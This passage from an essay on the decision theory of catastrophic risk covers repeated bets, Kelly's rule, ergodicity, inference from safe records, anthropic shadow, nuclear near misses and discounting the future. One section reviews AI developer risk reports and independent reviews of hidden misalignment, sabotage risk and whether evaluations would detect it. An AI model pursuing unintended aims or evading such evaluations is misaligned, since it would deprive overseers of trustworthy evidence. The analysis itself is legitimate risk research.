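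Another reader pointed out that AI research consists of many projects, each a small bet, so society can start small, expand what works and slow down when something goes wrong. This is good advice for nuclear reactors, since one reactor can fail without destroying the rest of the world. It also works for AI as long as failures are survivable and those of early systems reveal how later ones will fail. But dividing a project into steps does not reduce the stakes of a step that could itself cause extinction.

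### Small risks taken many times

The danger builds up even when each risk is far smaller than in Alexander's example. If each technology has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n.

| Risk of ruin from each technology | Chance of surviving 10 | Chance of surviving 100 | Chance of surviving 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
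| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who judged these technologies one at a time might approve them all. If each had a 99 per cent chance of doubling the world's wealth and a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, each would nearly double expected wealth. But after a hundred of them, humanity would probably be extinct, although it would be unimaginably rich if it survived.

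The table assumes that the risks are independent and do not shrink as people learn. If the 1 per cent instead reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a shared safeguard works, then either all the technologies are safe or all are deadly, and the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 99 per cent. Connections between technologies can therefore make total ruin less likely over a series, even though they make ordinary losses harder to average out.

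A gambler who takes many good bets can still lose heavily. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a coin-toss bet he had offered colleagues a few years earlier, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred, since he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, because he would need only 34 correct calls out of 100, but he could also lose $10,000 if he got every call wrong.

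Samuelson proved that if someone maximises expected utility (the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities) and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth a series of such bets could reach, they should refuse the series too. He explained that insurers make risk bearable by dividing it among more owners, and that his colleague should have asked for a hundred small bets, each risking $1 to win $2. Humanity can divide many financial losses this way, but it has nobody to share the risk of its own extinction with.

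### Local and systemic harm

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a general argument for precaution on how small risks accumulate. Someone who accepts a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept the next one. If each risk is, say, 1 in 10,000 and this continues indefinitely, the probability of eventual ruin approaches one.

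They restrict the argument to systemic harm, which spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. For local harm, which stays within limits, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They use this distinction to answer the objection that people risk death whenever they cross the road. One pedestrian's fatal mistake does not cause everyone else to make the same one, and others may learn from it. They attribute past progress to tinkering in which mistakes remained local.

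By this test, they treat nuclear power in small quantities as a local risk, though they would worry about using it on a very large scale. They treat genetically modified crops as a systemic risk because the plants can breed with wild ones and because farmers grow the same varieties over huge areas. They would therefore severely limit the crops, even without evidence of harm.

The distinction is useful, but it does not settle the case of the crops. CFCs damaged the ozone layer around the world, and governments still had time to stop their production. Anyone who claims that a technology threatens ruin must therefore explain how its harm could both spread everywhere and prevent recovery. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every route to disaster in a complex system, and that direct evidence of ruin would come too late. That is a good reason not to demand proof of danger, but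 a much weaker reason to assume that anything able to spread could end human life.

They also claim more than the mathematics supports when they say that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". A risk of 1 in 10,000 that people take once remains 1 in 10,000. Taking it 100 times raises the total risk to about 1 per cent, and the total reaches a half only after nearly 7,000 repetitions. The argument therefore has to account for how many times people take the risk.

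The last step of the argument treats the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But if refusing the technology also leaves some chance of extinction, its expected loss is infinite too. Comparing expected losses then can't show which option is safer, even if one carries a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and the other a 50% risk.

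### Averages over time

Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory makes a different argument against relying on averages. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he accepts using an average over possible outcomes only if many players pool their winnings, so that each receives something near the average, or if the average matches what one player experiences over time.

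*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) analyses a coin game in which heads raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. The average result of a toss is a gain of 5 per cent. Over time, however, a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent per toss. After 100 tosses, a starting dollar has become $131 on average, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a cent. A few very lucky players account for most of the average.

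If a thousand players shared their winnings after every toss, nearly all could grow rich together. There is only one human civilisation, so it cannot draw on the gains of luckier ones. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters criticises economic theory on these grounds, claiming that economists who maximise expected utility implicitly assume that people can share resources with copies of themselves in parallel universes.

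Economists have rejected the criticism. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility is a way of ranking uncertain prospects and does not require anyone to receive the average. People imagine outcomes that never happen whenever they decide under uncertainty. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) adds that Peters's approach has produced few testable predictions.

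Doctor and colleagues also show that maximising growth can lead to absurd choices. Suppose somebody with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round, leaving a small fraction of a cent. The second has a 99.99 per cent chance each round of multiplying the money by 10, and otherwise divides it by 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. The second gives a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. Yet the first has the higher average growth rate, because growth is averaged on a logarithmic scale, which gives enormous weight to the second's rare loss. A rule that puts avoiding ruin above everything else can thus recommend near-certain poverty to avoid a tiny chance of something slightly worse.

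Peters is right that a single civilisation can fare far worse than the average over its possible futures. But his method helps little with extinction. Peters and Gell-Mann say they did not develop it for a bet after which the player drops dead. Humanity, unlike that player, would die only if it lost. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the method still assigns the same infinitely bad growth rate to every gamble with any chance of extinction.

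### How much to stake depends on what one values

Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so every doubling counts as equally valuable, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Many people value money roughly this way, but they don't have to.

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011, reprinted from 1971), Samuelson accepts that an investor who follows Kelly's rule for long enough will almost certainly finish richer than one who follows a different rule. He denies that this makes Kelly's rule best for everybody, because someone with other preferences should choose a different stake, however long the game lasts. Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, agrees with him on this point.

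Alexander's coin shows how much difference this makes. The last column shows whether the player should accept a single flip when the only options are to stake everything or not play.

| What the player values | Best stake on each flip | Accept one all-or-nothing flip? |
|---|---:|---|
| Wealth itself | 100% | Yes |
| Square root of wealth | 80% | Yes |
| Logarithm of wealth | 50% | No |
| Minus one divided by wealth | 27% | No |

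The players in the first two rows give zero wealth a finite value, so good enough odds can make up for the chance of reaching it. Those in the last two rows treat zero as infinitely bad and would refuse the bet even with a 99.9999 per cent chance of winning. They refuse because of the value they put on having nothing, and the mathematics of repeated bets does not determine that value.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains why the disagreement does not fade over time. It studies how expected utility behaves over long periods of growth, and one of its examples is a population that may go extinct. Rare runs of extraordinary luck dominate the decision for someone less averse to risk than Kelly's investor, while rare disasters dominate it for someone more averse. The typical result is decisive only for someone exactly as averse as Kelly's investor,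 whose utility is logarithmic.

Caution about ruin does not always require a dislike of risk. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who is neutral about risk can behave as if losses matter more than gains once some states are catastrophic and permanent. Suppose a society gains one unit of benefit a year and expects to last 1,000 years. A technology would give it five extra units once, with a 1 per cent chance of ruin. The technology looks excellent only if the society ignores later years. Ruin would also end the benefits of those years, so the expected loss is 1 per cent of 1,000 units, or ten, which is twice the expected gain. The society should therefore refuse, even if it is neutral about risk.

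In the coin game, however, the possible winnings grow in proportion to the stake, so a player who cares only about average wealth should still bet everything. Counting the lost future makes ruin much worse, but whether the bet is worthwhile still depends on the size of the gain.

### Extinction is not a loss of money

The coin game understates the danger in one respect. A gambler who loses everything can get a job and return to the casino with new savings, but if humanity became extinct, nobody would be left to rebuild.

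Kelly's formula is also hard to apply here because it needs a quantity that people can stake in part. If that quantity is the world's wealth, the formula leaves out the value of people's lives. If it is population, using a logarithm implies that a fall from eight billion people to four billion is as bad as a fall from two people to one, which few would accept. Valuing a lost future requires a moral judgement about the people who would have lived in it, which the formula cannot supply.

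Alexander does not follow Kelly's rule strictly either. He concedes that every technology has some chance of destroying the world, and imagines that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001 per cent chance (1 in 100 billion) of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. A strict Kelly bettor would have refused the vaccine, because the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity for an all-or-nothing bet with any chance of total loss. Alexander says that such risks need different treatment from others, but he does not say that society should never take them.

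Taleb and colleagues make a similar exception for risks they call "practically of probability zero", pointing out that the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how small a probability must be before it can be ignored, and their assumption of an infinite loss cannot justify that threshold.

A favourable average does not settle whether to continue. Anyone judging a technology that could cause ruin should state the probability of ruin separately from the other harms, add it to the risks from other technologies, and compare the total with the risk of going without. A thousand technologies that each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin leave humanity with about a 90 per cent chance of survival. Whether their benefits justify a risk of about 10 per cent depends on what they are and how much the lost future would have been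 worth.

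## What a safe record shows about rare catastrophes

Nobody has measured how likely a typical technology is to cause an existential catastrophe. The most direct evidence is that none has done so yet, and premise 3, that the future will resemble the past, depends on how strong that evidence is. Doctors face the same problem on a smaller scale when they judge the risk of a new drug that killed nobody in its trials.

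### Inference from zero events

Suppose 300 patients take a drug and none dies of it. If each patient has a probability p of dying from the drug, the chance that all of n patients survive is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they don't reject is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the shortcut is called the rule of three. For 300 patients the limit is 3/300, so the drug could still kill as many as one patient in a hundred.

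Suppose that humanity has introduced 10,000 technologies without a catastrophe, and that each was an independent trial with the same risk. At 95 per cent confidence, that risk could be as high as 0.03 per cent per technology. At that risk, another 1,000 technologies would carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9997^1,000). This figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. It stays the same if the number of future technologies grows in proportion to the record, so after a million safe technologies, another 100,000 could still carry a 26 per cent chance.

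People often make a best guess using the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Laplace assumed that before any trials, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If 10,000 technologies have produced no catastrophes, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 10,002. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), or 9 per cent for another 1,000 technologies.

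Laplace's assumption is strange here, because it implies an even chance that the first technology would have ended humanity. Suppose someone instead sees an even chance that no technology can cause such a catastrophe, and otherwise reasons as Laplace did. After 10,000 safe technologies, this person is almost sure that catastrophe is impossible, and puts the chance of one in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 110,000. Reasonable people can therefore disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the same record. An advocate of acceleration who wants to use the lowest figure needs some reason besides the record to think that catastrophe may be impossible.

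### Bostrom's urn

All these figures rest on the assumption that future technologies will resemble past ones. Bostrom questioned this in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed. A black ball is, in Bostrom's words, a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). Humanity has drawn many balls and none has been black, but it cannot uninvent a technology.

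Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing mass destruction, no global authority can solve the worst problems between states, and at least a few people want to cause destruction. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so a technology that causes devastation by default (a "black ball") need not cause an existential catastrophe.

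To show how luck can contribute to a safe record, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicists who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction did not know about this difficulty when they began, and they did not choose it.

A safe draw is evidence about black balls only if the technology could have been one. However many bicycles and zips prove harmless, they say nothing about engineered viruses. If only five of the 10,000 technologies had the power to devastate civilisation, the relevant record has five trials. The 5 per cent test then allows a risk of up to 45 per cent for each similar technology, and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 7. (The shortcut 3/n works only for large n.)

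The contents of the urn may also change. Technologies combine, so a machine that prints DNA becomes more dangerous once software can design a virus for it to print. But vaccines and better government can make a later invention survivable, and engineers can avoid designs that they expect to be deadly. Counting draws cannot show which tendency is stronger. People have to study how a particular technology could cause a catastrophe and what would stop it to find out.

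### Rare losses that dominate the average

Even if the urn stays the same, a short record usually makes a technology with rare, extreme accidents look safer than it is. Suppose a technology does £1 million of damage in an ordinary year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs another £10 billion. Its true average cost is £11 million a year (1 + 0.001 × 10,000). It has a 90 per cent chance of going a century without an accident, and its average cost would then appear to be £1 million a year. If an accident happened during the century, the average would appear to be at least £101 million. These errors would balance out over many centuries, but about nine centuries in ten would make the technology look far safer than it is.

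Many kinds of disaster have no typical size. Suppose the chance that a disaster is bigger than x falls in proportion to x^−1.1, which is an example of a power law. The largest 0.1 per cent of disasters then account for about 53 per cent of all expected damage, yet a record of 100 disasters has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. If the chance fell in proportion to x^−1 or more slowly, the average size would be infinite, though in practice the world's population limits the number of deaths.

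Hydropower's safety record was misleading about the risk of rare catastrophes until the Banqiao dam failed. The risk of human extinction is even harder to judge from past records, because nobody could ever find an extinction in humanity's past.

### Survivorship

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2010 paper "Anthropic Shadow" that this gap in the record makes potentially deadly events look rarer than they are. They concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

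To illustrate their reasoning with numbers, suppose there are many planets where a supervolcano erupts in half of all generations, and life survives one eruption in ten. In each generation, 50 per cent of planets have no eruption, 5 per cent have one and survive, and 45 per cent die. Of every 55 planets that survive, only 5, or 9 per cent, have had an eruption. Survivors who estimate the rate from their own history alone would therefore get 9 per cent instead of 50. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already proposed an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure this kind of error. The parameter is the true rate divided by the apparent one, here 5.5.

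Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that, given survival, the true rate of eruptions is probably higher than the observed one. But he argues that this account leaves out survival itself, which is evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the survivors' planet has had one eruption in 11 generations. The survivors want to know whether the true chance of an eruption is 50 per cent or 9 per cent per generation.

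- Given that life survived, a history with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely at the higher rate.
- Survival for 11 generations is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate.

Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would give exactly the same odds about the coin, even though nobody's life depended on the tosses.

Thomas also uses a fishing example to explain why the opposite view is tempting. An angler whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so her catch is no evidence about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so this fact alone cannot make her evidence worthless. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point about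 a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky would have an unusual history, but the colour gives them no evidence about the danger beyond what the history already provides.

The reply depends on treating one's own existence as evidence. Thomas finds no good reason to think it matters that the number of observers depends on the eruptions. If he is right, defenders of technology may count humanity's survival in their favour, but only as much as any other record of zero events. He compares a history without fatal eruptions to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Heads must be rare, but it is probably not impossible.

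### Why the limit on natural risk does not cover technology

Humanity's record against natural dangers is long enough to be reassuring. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it only a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01 per cent a century. They also tested whether survivorship bias could have distorted the result, and found it unlikely.

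The limit on natural extinction risk does not apply to dangers that earlier humans never faced. Two million years without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses cannot show how safe it is to have them. The world has had rival nuclear powers for 77 years, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Even if technology had made extinction 1,000 times as likely as the natural limit, or 1 in 870 a year, humanity would have had a 92 per cent chance of surviving those years. Survival so far is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size, which would build up to about 11 per cent over a century.

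### Near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule of three, the record since 1949 is consistent with a yearly risk of up to nearly 4 per cent. Laplace's rule puts the risk at about 1.3 per cent a year, with an even chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 77 years. An attack need not lead to extinction, or even to a large war, but these figures show that a lifetime without one does little to prove that the risk is small.

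Near misses add information that a count of zero catastrophes leaves out. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine. Its captain reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Staff checked satellites and radar and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

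A 2014 report by Chatham House, a British research institute, listed 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them was 25 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 88 per cent. The outcomes don't show which estimate is right, since 13 cases without nuclear use are compatible with a risk of up to 21 per cent each.

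The details of each incident help more. The 1979 alarm is fairly reassuring because staff checked it against independent instruments that could expose a mistake. The 1962 and 1983 incidents are less reassuring because much depended on who happened to be on duty.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. The space shuttles had completed 24 flights before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. On several of those flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the boosters, and managers treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that some managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk of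 12 per cent.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses *Challenger* as a precedent for judging risks from AI. It argues that the engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials, and that decision-makers must often rely on imprecise and contested expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. Boisjoly's warning was useful without a precise number because he could explain what would fail and why.

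### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate a risk from theory when they have no record, and the result can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

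P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

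The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left reactions involving lithium-7 out of their model. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

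Particle accelerators are their main case. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, which is far higher than the calculated risk.

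Ord and colleagues add that the collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom found that the argument wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Thomas also applies his reply to Tegmark and Bostrom's model, so if he is right, the original inference was better than its critics thought. Either way, specialists have disagreed for years about a basic step in an argument for the whole planet's safety.

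The formula does not show that particle accelerators are dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If the argument behind that figure had a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in a billion chance of following if it was, the risk would be 10^−18. Mangano's figure would be far too low, but the risk would still be negligible. However, few people have any idea how likely disaster would be if the argument failed.

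Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued in 2008 that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, the same physics suggested that they would keep an electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth for billions of years, would already have revealed the danger. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There is a danger only if all three arguments fail. No comparable natural experiment exists for a new pathogen or a more capable AI system.

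One objection is that doubt about a calculation could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to do so. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their own argument is wrong, the risk in the safety report would still be about one in ten million, 100 times the original figure.

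### What forecasters disagree about

Where both records and calculations are weak, people turn to forecasters. Clancy's estimates are based on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The table gives the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

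| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

The groups agree about natural causes, where the record is longest. They differ by a factor of seven or eight on AI and nuclear war, and by a factor of 100 on engineered pathogens.

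In the institute's 2024 follow-up, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their disagreement. Afterwards, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Yet both groups thought a very bad outcome from AI quite likely over the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent respectively. Much of the dispute concerned how fast the world changes and who bears the burden of proof. The groups also disagreed about whether AI's risks resemble those of earlier technologies. The sceptics started from the rarity of extinction and wanted strong evidence to move them, while the worried group gave more weight to the prospect of machines more capable than people.

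The institute's next follow-up, in 2025, compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which weakens one reason for trusting the superforecasters more on extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But people who made better short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the experts may still be wrong about AI's dangers even though they forecast its progress slightly better.

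### A record that is safe for the wrong reason

AI companies now use their own records in arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

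In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

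What a model's safe record shows about later models depends on why the model has been safe. If good safeguards are the reason, they may keep a stronger model safe too, but if the model is unable to do much damage, its record is little evidence about a successor that can. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on weeks of public use without a major incident. That was sensible evidence about the same model in similar use, but much weaker evidence about the next one.

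The protection from limited capability may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

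## How much the loss of humanity's future should count

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of human extinction, people would still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later lives. Philosophers dispute whether the absence of those later lives is a further loss and, if so, how large.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Derek Parfit*, he thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. But he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

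Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He would be wrong if only deaths mattered, because with today's population the 99 per cent war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the total war only another 80 million. But the survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild within some centuries. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The total war would end that future, along with the art, science, music and philosophy that Thorstad lists in *High risk, low reward*.

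### Whose wellbeing counts

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, in this case the 8 billion now alive. If they have an average of 40 years left, extinction would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. People who are never born lose nothing on this view, because they never exist to suffer a loss. On an impersonal view, the wellbeing of people who might exist later also counts in full. If ten billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, they would live 10^19 years in total, about 30 million times the 320 billion years lost by people now alive.

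The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child. Parfit's main objection to it concerns a community that chooses a risky energy policy. The policy raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. It also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object on their behalf, which is hard to believe.

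Those who hold the impersonal view can easily object to the loss of humanity's future, because they compare the lives in each outcome, whether or not the same people lead them. But if each happy life makes the world better, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent years looking for a theory that avoids it.

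Someone can think extinction is worse than the deaths alone without taking the impersonal view. Many people care about what their children, countries or fields of research will become, and extinction would defeat those hopes. This makes the loss to the living greater, but hardly 30 million times greater.

### Bostrom on delay and risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space, which seems to favor haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If advanced technology allowed ten billion people to live around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at a time. Each century of delay would therefore mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for each second. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^38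 lives a century.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only part of the future and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the settled galaxies would flourish for T years, a delay of d years loses d/T of their value, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses 1/100 of it. The losses are equal when d = T/100. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

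The possible loss of a long future is a serious problem for the case for acceleration. If the future would last a billion years, reaching all of it ten years sooner is worth no more than avoiding a 1 in 100 million risk of losing it. This argument favours delay only if the delay reduces the risk, since a pause that left the risk unchanged would waste time.

Bostrom accepts that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, since people now alive will die of old age if progress is too slow. He thinks it would be overconfident to say there is less than about a 1 per cent chance that some of them will live to benefit from settling space. Those who care only about the living must therefore weigh deaths from ageing against deaths in a catastrophe. Bostrom tried to calculate this balance in a 2026 paper.

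### Discounting

Bostrom's ten million years also depends on giving distant wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing. Economists usually discount later benefits. Leaving out uncertainty, a standard formula for the annual rate is

r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of wellbeing merely because it comes later. If δ is 1 per cent, η is 2 and g is 2 per cent, the discount rate is 5 per cent.

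The ηg part of the discount rate applies to money. If people a century from now are richer, an extra £100 will do less for them than for someone today, but their pain will hurt just as much. Only δ applies to wellbeing, and even a small δ has a large effect. At 1 per cent a year, an endless future at the present level of wellbeing is worth the same as 100 undiscounted years of it. Delaying the whole future by a year then loses about 1 per cent of its value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of one year instead of ten million. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth a delay of ten years. The economist Charles Jones's results on AI risk also change when the rate is low.

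One argument for discounting future wellbeing is that people do it in their own lives, and governments should respect their citizens' preferences. Another is that people may owe more to their own children than to strangers in the distant future. A third is that, without discounting, the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything for its successors. The issue divided economists after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government, which called for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006) objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this recommendation depended decisively on a discount rate close to zero.

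The main argument against discounting future wellbeing is that the date of a harm seems morally irrelevant. In Parfit's example, a man leaves a trap on his land that maims a five-year-old child ten years later, and he is to blame although the child did not exist when he left it. Discounting over long periods also leads to conclusions that few would defend. At 1 per cent a year, one death today is as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. The preferences of people now alive may be a good guide to how they should spread their own consumption over their lives, but they are a poor reason to count other people's deaths for less. Special duties to one's children do not justify giving people steadily less weight the later they live either, since a stranger born in 3000 is no closer to us than one born in 4000.

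Future wellbeing is also uncertain, because humanity may not survive to enjoy it. Stern used a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for this. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Using this kind of discount, called a hazard rate, does not mean valuing later people less. A calculation that already includes the chance of extinction should not also apply this discount, because that would count the risk twice.

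### A constant risk shortens the future

Thorstad argues that the chance of extinction can greatly reduce the value of preventing it. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gains a century's value only by surviving that century, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

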